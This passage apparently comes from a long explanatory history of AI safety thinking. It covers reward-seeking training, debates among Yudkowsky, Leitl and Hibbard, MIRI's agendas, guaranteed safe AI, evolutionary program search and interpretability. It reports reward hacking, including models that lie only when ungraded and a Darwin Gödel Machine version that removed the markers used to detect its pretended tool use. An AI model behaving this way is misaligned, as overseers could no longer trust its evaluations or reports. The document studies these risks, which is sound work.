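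When developers catch a model lying, they can train it not to, but this modern form of culling could go wrong. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may learn only that graders punish lying in situations of that kind. It would then do better on every later test of honesty, but might still lie when it thought nobody was grading. Researchers could not tell such a model from an honest one by its behaviour alone, which is one reason they also try to read models' internal workings.

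It is not yet clear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

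### Why a trait spreads in training

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for explaining such differences. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and the researchers verified it in several training set-ups. Until then people had mostly argued about these pressures in words, as Metzger and Yudkowsky did about evolution.

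One of its predictions is that, with the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a single task. It can succeed with a trick that suits only that task or by working out what the grader wants, and training has up to 10,000 chances to reinforce either. If the attempts are instead split evenly among 100 different tasks, each task-specific trick gets at most 100 chances, but working out what the grader wants is useful in every task and can still get 10,000.

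*Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, came to a similar conclusion. Even if thinking about reward is rare at the start of training, enough variety in the training can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

The obvious remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more kinds of examples. In the apocryphal story of the Army's tank-detecting network, pictures of tanks on sunny days would have fixed the problem. More examples would not fix a reward-seeker, because it would work out what they were meant to teach and get those right as well.

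But variety also favours good strategies that work everywhere, such as finding out what the user really wants and doing it. When the grader rewards exactly that, such a model scores as well as a reward-seeker, so training favours neither. The reward-seeker gains an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes, for example by accepting code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers can reduce that advantage by correcting the grader, or by telling the model during training that it may exploit the grader's mistakes, so that it does not learn to defy instructions. Correcting the grader works only for mistakes the developers have found, and Højmark and colleagues say that giving the model permission helps only partly.

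## How did the expected order of arrival shape safety research?

Yudkowsky, Leitl, Hibbard and Wilson all feared that somebody would build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to make one safe. Yudkowsky wanted to solve the safety problem early enough for the first AI to be Friendly. Leitl wanted to delay AI and make humans less vulnerable in the meantime, and Hibbard wanted governments to regulate it. Wilson wanted to look hard for a verifiable design and, if there was none, perhaps to enhance human intelligence before anyone built an AGI. The choice between these plans depended largely on how much time people would have and whether anyone could extend it.

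### Leitl and Yudkowsky on delay

Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians' list in June 2002. Leitl's strongest objection was that a self-improving AI would grow through "giant, yet uncharted expanses of complexity", and that no human could know its path. He expected such an AI to wipe out life on Earth by default, as a side effect of its growth, and he did not trust "anybody who goes on two legs" to build one.

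Yudkowsky answered that he wanted the AI to learn how people reach and improve their moral judgements, so that it could catch its makers' mistakes, and that he was not trying to constrain its growth. This answers only part of the objection, because an AI that learned the wrong lesson might not recognise the mistake, and he did not explain how its makers would find out in time.

Yudkowsky's strongest objection was that Leitl had no practical way to delay AI. Leitl hoped to upload people first, but uploading millions of them would take enormous computing power. Yudkowsky asked why nobody with access to that much power would already have built an AI on the computers "lying around in the basement". He also argued that attempts to slow research would slow the wrong people first, stopping universities and nonprofits before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue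 states.

Leitl had once sketched a plan in an online chat. A small group of uploads would not make themselves smarter until they had scanned a few million people and spread the copies over the solar system. He later called this only a sample, and when Yudkowsky pressed him for an alternative, he replied, "I don't have a specific scenario." His general model did allow people to influence how many AIs took off and how strongly each one's growth drove further growth. The strength of that feedback could matter a great deal. An AI that doubles its ability every month is about 4,000 times as capable after a year, while one that doubles it every six months is only four times as capable. But Leitl named no action that would change either the number of AIs or the strength of the feedback.

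They also disagreed about what a successful AI should do. Yudkowsky had speculated that it might control matter so completely that it could block a murder as an operating system blocks a forbidden command. Leitl called absolute enforcement evil, whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between stopping a gunman this way and threatening him with prison, except that the threat causes more fear. He added that the scenario was separate from Friendly AI and that he wished he had never raised it. But the two were hard to separate, because he also thought the first powerful AI might decide the outcome for everyone.

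### Hibbard's case for regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that SIAI had left politics out. SIAI relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get Friendliness right. Hibbard thought that corporations and governments would choose the goals instead of the researchers. Corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued political and military power. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and thought that only regulation, driven by a strong public movement, could make those organisations protect everyone's interests.

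Yudkowsky expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". In the discussion that followed, Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. Governments could regulate AI and experts could review it if it improved gradually, but not if one project made a sudden leap.

Hibbard accepted this framing. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and superintelligence, partly because a machine would need long experience to acquire good judgement. He thought voters would demand action once intelligent machines started to surprise people, and the government might then fund a safe AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected outlaw projects to fall behind because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He thought regulation could wait until somebody made a breakthrough, but conceded that it would come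 too late if the singularity arrived very quickly.

Hibbard was right about who would own the computers, but he wanted regulators to check an AI's values and had no reliable way for them to do it.

### Yudkowsky stops building

Yudkowsky originally wanted to hurry because he believed a careless project might win. He argued in 2001 that, given enough computing power, directed evolution would match or surpass design, and that a project which skipped the work on Friendliness would then finish first. He thought humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each project independently has a 95% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 60% for ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred.

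In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls asking himself late in 2002 what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would actually have done. He concluded that it would have killed everyone, to the extent that the proposal was coherent enough to do anything. He decided to say "I'm not ready" and stop planning to write code. This was embarrassing in a field where people respected working programs, or at least the claim that they needed only money to start.

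He had been comparing himself with rivals, and now decided that he was "not being graded on a curve". Being the most careful project in the world would not help if the most careful project still got it wrong. (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, dates his realisation that the problem would be hard to 2003.)

He still thought that someone else might build a careless AI first, but he had changed his estimate of his own chances of building a safe one. If, for example, a rival's AI would be fatal with 90% probability and his own with only 20%, he should hurry to be first. But if his own would also be fatal with 90% probability, he gains nothing by being first and does better to spend the time learning how to lower that probability.

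He also remained interested in the alternative of enhancing human intelligence. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on it, and offered them his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the US drug regulator. Computers kept getting faster, and he did not expect anyone to meet these conditions.

Shane Legg, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay in 2008, thought the new plan was risky too, because anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness before building an AGI would be unlikely to be the first to build one. Another reader replied that finishing sooner was pointless if the plan did not lead to a good outcome.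 Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a theory of Friendliness would also have to be useful to whoever built AGI first.

### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky set out the strategic argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. When he announced the draft, he asked people to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*.

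The chapter describes a possible "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on whichever AI first passes some threshold of ability. This requires that a hostile first AI could wipe out humanity, and that a Friendly one could stop hostile AIs from appearing or doing harm. An AI might cross the threshold when its self-improvement sustains itself, or when it gains control of a unique resource, such as most of the computers on the internet.

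Yudkowsky compared this with other possibilities:

| What AIs can do | What people have to achieve |
|---|---|
| The first AI can destroy humanity if hostile and protect it if Friendly | One group must make a Friendly AI on the first try, before anyone else builds a worse one |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can hold off a few hostile ones | Most projects must succeed, so laws and shared methods help |
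| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI with human help can hold off any number of hostile ones | One project must succeed at some point |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Every project must succeed forever, which is hopeless |

Nobody can choose which row applies, because that is a fact about AI. Yudkowsky thought the first row was the most probable and the right one to prepare for. If AI turned out to improve slowly, people could change their strategy and still use the work they had done for the harder case.

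That argument works only if someone solves the hard problem in time. If the solution takes fifty years and AI arrives in twenty, the unfinished work won't help, and solving an easier problem might have been more useful. Also, methods for an AI that rewrites its own code using proofs may not apply to a network that people train, even if the network improves slowly.

Yudkowsky's chapter is more accurate about how this could go wrong. He described researchers who accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how they combine, and who vaguely expect the result to be friendly. He warned that the most powerful techniques were poorly suited to Friendly AI, because neural networks are opaque and evolved code may do "something else on the side". His "nightmare scenario" was that these techniques would mature first, and that people who wanted a safe AI would have to redo three decades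 of work.

### Why faster computers looked dangerous

While most forecasters asked how much hardware an AI needs, Yudkowsky asked how much its builders need to understand, and argued that they need to understand less as hardware improves. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced intelligence with an immense amount of computation and no understanding. But the builders of a Friendly AI need to know what goals to give it and how to keep those goals stable, however much computing power they have.

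Faster computers therefore make it easier to succeed at AI while failing at Friendliness, the only combination he thought unacceptable. He counted any technology that increased computing power as "a net negative", other things being equal. But he did not want governments to restrict supercomputers. He expected the whole AI community to fight such rules, and thought the rules would achieve little because the raw materials for AI were already in people's phones and dishwashers.

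Bostrom developed the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, he added that fast hardware could make the takeoff more abrupt. If computers double in power every 18 months, and the right software appears ten years after an affordable machine could first have run it, the developer can run about 100 copies for the original price of one. People would have less time to respond, and small projects, which Bostrom expected to be less careful, would have a better chance of winning. Faster hardware had also given people the internet, which helped them think about AI risk together, but Bostrom suspected that existing hardware was already good enough for this.

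Kenzi Amodei, whose views the summary includes, doubted that last step, because people in the 1960s could have said the same and would have been wrong. She also argued that waiting may be more dangerous than Bostrom thought. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something may stop civilisations at an early stage. An AI that took over the universe would be as visible as its makers would have been, so if we have not yet passed the obstacle, it is probably something other than AI, and it may stop us before AI arrives.

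The hardware argument is plausible, but it assumes that computing power doesn't help safety research. That was true of the kind of safety research Yudkowsky did, which was mathematics done on paper, but it is less true of research on trained models, which requires powerful models and computers to run them.

### Decision theory and self-reference

By 2010 SIAI had turned its strategy into a research plan. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) proposed work on AIs that keep their goals while modifying themselves, safe brain emulation, models of AI risk, and better institutions, including ways to avoid an arms race. SIAI, and then MIRI, put most of its technical effort into the work on self-modifying AIs.

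Yudkowsky and his colleagues, like Wilson, wanted to guarantee what an AI would try to do, rather than what would happen. A self-improving AI might have to make a million successive changes to its own code without a disastrous one. Testing could hardly establish that every change was safe enough, so MIRI looked for proofs.

An AI that can rewrite itself can also replace the rule by which it makes decisions. Suppose a driver who is good at judging who will pay finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift for $100, to be paid in town. A person who always does whatever has the best consequences from now on would not pay in town, because the rescue would already have happened. The driver predicts this and leaves them in the desert. An AI that followed this rule and expected to meet such drivers would rewrite itself to keep such bargains, and its builders would have analysed a rule that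 it no longer used. Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted to find a decision theory that an AI would have no reason to abandon.

Self-reference caused another problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents". An AI wants to build a successor that is cleverer than itself, so it cannot foresee everything the successor will do. It would like to reason as follows:

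1. The successor acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's actions are safe.

If both AIs use the same axioms, the first AI can justify the second step only by proving that its own axioms never prove anything false. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result related to Gödel's, rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor's own successor would need even weaker axioms, and the AIs would become worse at reasoning with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this but considered none of them satisfactory.

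This was an obstacle for anyone who wanted Wilson's structural verification or a Gödel machine that could verify its own successors. Developers can train a neural network without solving it, because they do not require a proof.

### MIRI's agendas from 2014 to 2024

Soares and Benja Fallenstein brought these problems together in MIRI's 2014 agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They added logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and corrigibility (how to build an AI that does not resist correction). They defended the order of work with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, and this later helped people build practical programs.

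MIRI was preparing for a kind of AI that its director, Muehlhauser, did not expect to come first. He expected a kluge of machine learning instead. MIRI's agenda makes sense if such a kluge could never be safe, or if the theory would help people understand it. Shannon's chess example is only weak support for the second possibility, because chess programmers knew exactly what winning meant and could choose their program's design.

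In 2016, the year DeepMind's trained program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Jessica Taylor and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, assumed that developers would build powerful AI with methods like those already in use. They asked, for example, how a system could detect that its training examples fit more than one rule and ask people which rule they meant. That might have helped Yudkowsky's trainers, whose 15 pictures did not settle how the AI should treat molecular smiley faces. But in 2017 MIRI set most of this work aside for new research, which it kept largely private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the new research had largely failed.

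Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI spent its first two decades as a technical institute "without much involvement in policy". In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

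Yudkowsky thus came round to much of what Leitl had wanted in 2002, though at the time he had called the hope of slowing AI "wishful thinking". He has also recently argued for enhancing human intelligence while AI is on hold. Hardware had changed too. In 2008 he imagined that somebody might build an AI on ordinary computers, but the leading models of the 2020s need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Inspectors can find these centres, which gave Leitl's plan a practical means of enforcement that neither man had foreseen.

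### Research on trained systems

While MIRI worked on theory, other people started from systems that learn. One of them was Dario Amodei, who took part in a conversation about SIAI between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Amodei doubts that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI are the right concepts and thinks it most likely that they "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn compares SIAI's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replies that the bomb might look very different from what they imagine and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

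Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also thought SIAI was assuming an AI that rewrites its own code. He imagined a program more like Google Maps, which would report the best way to reach a goal and leave people to act on it. Tallinn answered that such a program would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next step and carried that step out. Developers later turned language models into agents in much this way, so Tallinn was right about this. Karnofsky still had a point, since the agents did not have to rewrite their own code to become useful or dangerous.

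*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, took its problems from machine learning. One was how to stop a cleaning robot from earning its reward by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. The next year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to do what the network scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, although a backflip would have been hard to define by hand. The researchers included Amodei and Legg, who had criticised Yudkowsky's order of work in 2008. Developers later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

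The method resembles Hibbard's 2001 plan for machines that learn to recognise human happiness, and has the same weakness that Yudkowsky found in that plan. But there is no sign that the idea came from Hibbard. Engineers who wanted to reward something they could not define would naturally think of learning it from people.

The early debate's influence on some of the people is clearer than its influence on their methods. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, had written a paper on self-reference with Yudkowsky and others. Tallinn, who became a major funder of safety research, said in 2011 that SIAI was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. People at SIAI wanted a safe design to come first, but SIAI also helped to speed up the trained route. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through an SIAI conference, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky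 had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

### Did the early focus cost the field years?

Amodei's and Legg's objections suggest that the expected order of arrival shaped safety research. In their view, researchers should have stayed close to the systems people were building, and a decade of work on ideal reasoners went into problems developers never had to face. The record partly supports this view. No leading model relies on MIRI's decision theories or its results about self-reference, and MIRI itself gave up on much of its later research.

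But it is hard to say what SIAI could have done with trained systems in 2003. Neural networks could not yet hold a conversation or follow an instruction, and the 2017 method depended on advances in deep learning that came after 2010. SIAI also employed only a few people, so the field could not have lost many years of researchers' work before those advances. The loss was probably greater in the 2010s, when trained systems were improving quickly and MIRI attracted talented mathematicians who might have studied them. Even that is uncertain, because the methods developed for trained systems have not solved the problem either.

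Hibbard's complaint about politics has held up better. He told SIAI (now MIRI) in 2003 that safety would need a public movement and government regulation, and the institute made policy its priority in 2024. People could have started building expertise and support without knowing which kind of AI would come first. But they might have found few listeners in 2003, and Hibbard himself had thought regulation could wait for a breakthrough.

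### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still want proofs of safety, although most of them no longer expect anyone to design the whole mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The paper argues that developers of sufficiently capable or dangerous systems should have to provide such evidence, as builders of other critical infrastructure do.

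The verifier can check a plan without anyone knowing how the AI thinks or what goals it has. As an invented example, suppose a trained AI controls the gates of a reservoir that can hold 100 units of water and now contains 70. According to the world model, at most 5 units flow in each hour. The AI proposes to keep the gates shut for four hours. The verifier calculates that the level cannot exceed 90 and approves the plan. It would reject a plan to keep the gates shut for seven hours, because the level could reach 105.

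This avoids the hardest part of Wilson's programme, since the people in charge design only the checker and the AI can come from any route. But if a storm brings in 10 units an hour, the reservoir overflows despite a correct proof. Engineers can allow for storms with a safety margin. It is much harder to write a world model that covers everything a general-purpose AI might do to people, or a specification that defines harm. Loosemore made a similar objection to Wilson's bounds on goals, and the new approach overcomes it only for narrow tasks.

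There is also little evidence that guaranteed safe AI came from Wilson or SIAI. Computer scientists have proved programs correct since the 1960s and have long used such proofs for computer chips and aircraft software. They could have developed this approach without reading SL4.

The largest attempt to apply the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA planned to develop tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to pay a separate team to adapt machine learning to work with those tools. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a grant listing, puts the budget for that team at £18 million.

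ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing a team. ARIA (2025) explained in November that, after looking at the progress of the last four or five leading models, it now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default". Once again, researchers had changed a plan because of what they expected to arrive first, but this time the designers were counting on trained systems to come first and do some of the work.

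The programme continues in 2026 under Nora Ammann, with new funding open. ARIA says it is expanding the work on tools and moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to begin, because a chip or a program can be described much more exactly than a city or a person.

Trained models have already made proofs of this kind much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years and were impractical for most software. Claude's proofs are about ordinary programs, whereas Wilson had wanted proofs about the AI's own goals, and nobody has a comparable proof about Claude.

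## Which route led to the AI of 2026?

Nobody has a proof about Claude's goals, partly because nobody wrote the program that the proof would have to cover. Engineers wrote the software that trains Claude, and the training process produced the enormous collection of numbers that determines what Claude does. This is much closer to the emergent route than to the designed one, although the numbers came from gradient descent rather than the evolution that Leitl and Molloy expected.

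### What one trial can teach

Gradient descent and evolutionary search both start with a bad guess and improve it in many small steps. They differ in how much information they get from each attempt. Suppose a program has to work out what a café charges for a coffee and for a cake. Its first piece of data is a bill of 11 for three coffees and one cake. It starts by guessing 1 for each, so it predicts a bill of 4.

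| | Coffee | Cake | Predicted bill | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| After one random change | 1.50 | 0.30 | 4.80 | 6.20 |
| After one step of gradient descent | 1.84 | 1.28 | 6.80 | 4.20 |

The random change brings the prediction closer, so an evolutionary search keeps it. The real prices are 3 and 2, so the new guess for coffee is better and the new guess for cake is worse. But the trial produced only one score for the pair, and that score doesn't show which change helped.

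Because the bill has three coffees and one cake, a change in the coffee price affects the total three times as much as the same change in the cake price, so gradient descent raises the coffee guess three times as much. Each change is a step size, here 0.02, times twice the error, times the number of items. If the next bill is 7 for one coffee and two cakes, gradient descent corrects the cake guess more. After enough passes over the two bills, the guesses settle at 3 for coffee and 2 for cake.

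A neural network has connection strengths instead of prices, and its signals pass through many layers. A procedure called backpropagation starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change to each connection would have affected the result. A single trial therefore gives a separate correction for every connection, and calculating them all takes roughly twice as much computing as producing the answer, however large the network is.

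Random changes become less useful as networks grow, because most of a random change is irrelevant to the error. For small steps, a typical random change to n connections has about 1/√n of the effect of a gradient step of the same size, and half of such changes increase the error. For the checkers program Blondie24, with 5,000 connections, the fraction is about 1/70, which is enough for evolution to work. With a billion connections it is about 1/30,000, and even the best of a million random changes would have only about 1/6,500 of the effect of a gradient step. Averaging many random trials gives a rough estimate of the gradient, but the number of trials needed grows with the network.

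Gradient descent, unlike evolution, needs small changes to have small effects that a computer can calculate. Thompson could not have used it on his chip, because each of the 1,800 bits was either 0 or 1 and no formula connected them to the output voltage. Reinforcement learning on language models falls between the two methods. The grader gives one score to a whole attempt, as a fitness function does, but the training software can still calculate how each connection affected the model's chance of making that attempt.

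Some people nevertheless describe gradient descent as a kind of natural selection, in which circuits inside the network compete and the useful ones survive. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from this "circuit Darwinism" and came to think that it assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as a circuit. The comparison may still turn out to be useful, but in a selectionist process variants arise before selection keeps some of them, whereas gradient descent calculates each change before making it.

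### What the builders decide

The builders of a language model still design much of it. They choose the architecture, the training data and the objective. The architecture is usually a version of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It has many similar layers, in which some parts move information between the words of a text and others process the information at each word. The model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text, and later a grader scores its attempts at tasks.

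Companies also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's long document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, explains the reasons for many of its guidelines. Yudkowsky had also wanted to teach an AI the reasons behind people's judgements, but his design had a goal system with known parts that would use those reasons. Anthropic uses its document in training, which adjusts the same collection of numbers that holds Claude's factual knowledge, and nobody decides which of those numbers will represent honesty.

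In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener can choose the species and put up a trellis, but cannot determine the plant's exact shape. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), who wants governments to forbid AGI, similarly writes that training "grows" or "finds" the numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to improve a score.

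Mechanisms that emerge in training can be quite orderly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" made the line more likely to end in "green", but only when the researchers intervened at the break between the two lines. The model had learned to select a rhyme in advance and write towards it, although its basic training had been to predict one word at a time.

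This is emergence in the mild sense that Chalmers described in 1990, because the designers weren't trying to produce planning. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported a larger structure of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that models can report and reason with a small, privileged set of their internal representations, which sits on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. Psychologists similarly distinguish what people can consciously access from what they can't, though the researchers took no position on whether models have experiences. Goertzel had hoped to produce reflective awareness by building a particular feedback loop into Novamente, whereas something with a few of the same functions formed in language models without anyone building it.

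### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares titled the second chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that AIs run on computers but "are unlike traditional handcrafted software". The book's main claim, which Lawfare quotes, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. This leaves open whether people could one day build a safe superintelligence by other means, as Yudkowsky once planned to do.

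In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop their work, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI.

Yudkowsky did not expect trained networks to get as far as they have. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would become. But he had considered that opaque methods might succeed first, and in 2008 he called this a "nightmare scenario", so he underestimated how well such methods would work more than how dangerous their success would be.

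### How the other predictions turned out

In 1999 Leitl wrote that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He has been right about minds so far, since nobody has written one by hand, and none of the leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of Cyc, Novamente or Yudkowsky's five levels. A Transformer's builders supply a few kinds of layer, and the network forms its concepts and its ways of combining them during training.

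This is weaker evidence against design than it looks, because hardly anyone tried to build a designed AGI. SIAI never built its seed AI, and Webmind ran out of money. Goertzel is still trying, with a system called Hyperon, and thinks language models lack the architecture needed for human-level AGI. He expects some combination of technologies to produce AGI around 2029, possibly a little sooner.

The most accurate prediction has been that people could get useful results without understanding them. Holland and Hillis had seen this happen on a small scale, and Wilson conceded that it might be enough for AGI. Yudkowsky also deserves credit for arguing that faster hardware would reduce how much an AI's builders needed to understand.

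Loosemore was partly right too. He had said that researchers would have to build many systems and measure them to discover how a mind's local rules affect its overall behaviour. Developers now do much of their work this way, training small models with different designs before they commit to a large one. By measuring models, they have also found regularities in overall behaviour, known as scaling laws, that they did not derive from the rules for adjusting connections. These laws let them forecast how much a model's prediction error will fall with more computing power. But Loosemore also thought that researchers should begin with designs close to human psychology, and the Transformer is not close to it.

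Leitl's other main prediction, that evolution would produce AI, was wrong. He said that evolution was the only all-purpose method people knew how to program for producing other methods, but backpropagation was already widely used when he wrote. Legg came much closer in 2009 when he guessed that machine learning would perform the cortex's functions before neuroscientists could explain how it works. Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain region by region has not produced any leading model.

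These forecasters also seem to have overlooked human writing, which became the most important ingredient. Language models learn to imitate human thought from text that billions of people have written, so building them required neither mapping the brain nor rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn concepts from experience, but he mostly described the AI's own experience.

### Breeding programs with a language model

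Evolutionary search has returned in a smaller role. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which breeds computer programs to solve problems whose answers a computer can score. It works in a loop:

1. The system picks some of the best programs found so far and shows them to a language model, along with their scores.
2. The language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The system runs the new programs and scores them.
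4. The promising ones go into a database, from which the system picks the next parents.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve uses the loop Holland described, except that the changes are no longer blind. Leitl complained in 2001 that mutations in artificial systems nearly always break something, but a language model trained on millions of programs can move a piece of code and leave the rest working. AlphaEvolve therefore has some of the evolvability Leitl wanted, but this came from gradient descent on human code, not from a long period of learning to evolve.

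Yudkowsky had imagined an AI choosing between many blind mutations and a few well-considered changes. AlphaEvolve falls in between, since it uses much more computation on each suggestion than a genetic algorithm does but still tests a great many suggestions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the same month, applies the method to an AI's own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful before making it, whereas this one makes the change and then tests it on programming tasks. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including low-scoring ones, because their descendants may be excellent. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, its score rose from 20% to 50%.

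The language model at its core stayed the same, though. Only the program around the model evolved, including its tools for editing files and the way it chose between several attempted solutions. The experiment also produced a small example of the problem that worried Yudkowsky. The researchers tried to evolve a version that no longer pretended to have used its tools, and they used special markers in its output to detect the pretence. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

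In October 2025 a group that included Schmidhuber introduced a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Because they had noticed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, they chose parents by how well their whole line of descendants performed. This was a direct attempt to select for evolvability, 24 years after Leitl complained that nobody seemed to be testing the idea.

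### How close is this to seed AI?

As of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. They can do much of what Yudkowsky described a seed AI doing in the middle stages of its development, such as working out what a piece of code is for and inventing and testing new algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to suggest changes to code, sped up one component of the software that trains Gemini, shortening that training by about 1%.

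Yudkowsky had expected that, in the last stage, the AI would understand how its parts together produce intelligence and then redesign them. A language model can read the software that trains it, but most of its abilities are in the trained numbers, which it can't read like source code. To produce a better model, it changes the training, runs it again and measures the result, roughly as a human engineer would. Sullivan had predicted this kind of difficulty for an evolved mind made of "a cryptic mess of intelligent code". Leitl had replied that many copies of such a mind would work on improving it anyway, and that is also happening.

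Because of this detour, each round of improvement takes longer than editing a program would. A large training run needs a data centre and usually takes weeks or months, which gives people time to examine each new model before they use it. But the detour also means that goals do not carry over automatically. Yudkowsky's seed AI would have checked every change against the goals it already had. A new language model gets its goals from its own training, so people have to check it even if its predecessor was safe.

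Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 1998 about whether improvements would get bigger or smaller as an AI improved itself. The feedback that Yudkowsky predicted now exists, though it works through companies with thousands of employees. A saving of 1% is far from a chain reaction, but one result from one early system doesn't show how strong the feedback will become.

### Can people read what has grown?

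People might still come to understand a mind that nobody specified in advance. Until recently, most researchers thought this would be very hard. Amodei recalls that when he and his colleagues looked inside language models after 2021, a few neurons had an obvious meaning, but the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of different words and concepts.

The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts into cleaner "features". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Lindsey and colleagues used related methods and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts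 they tried.

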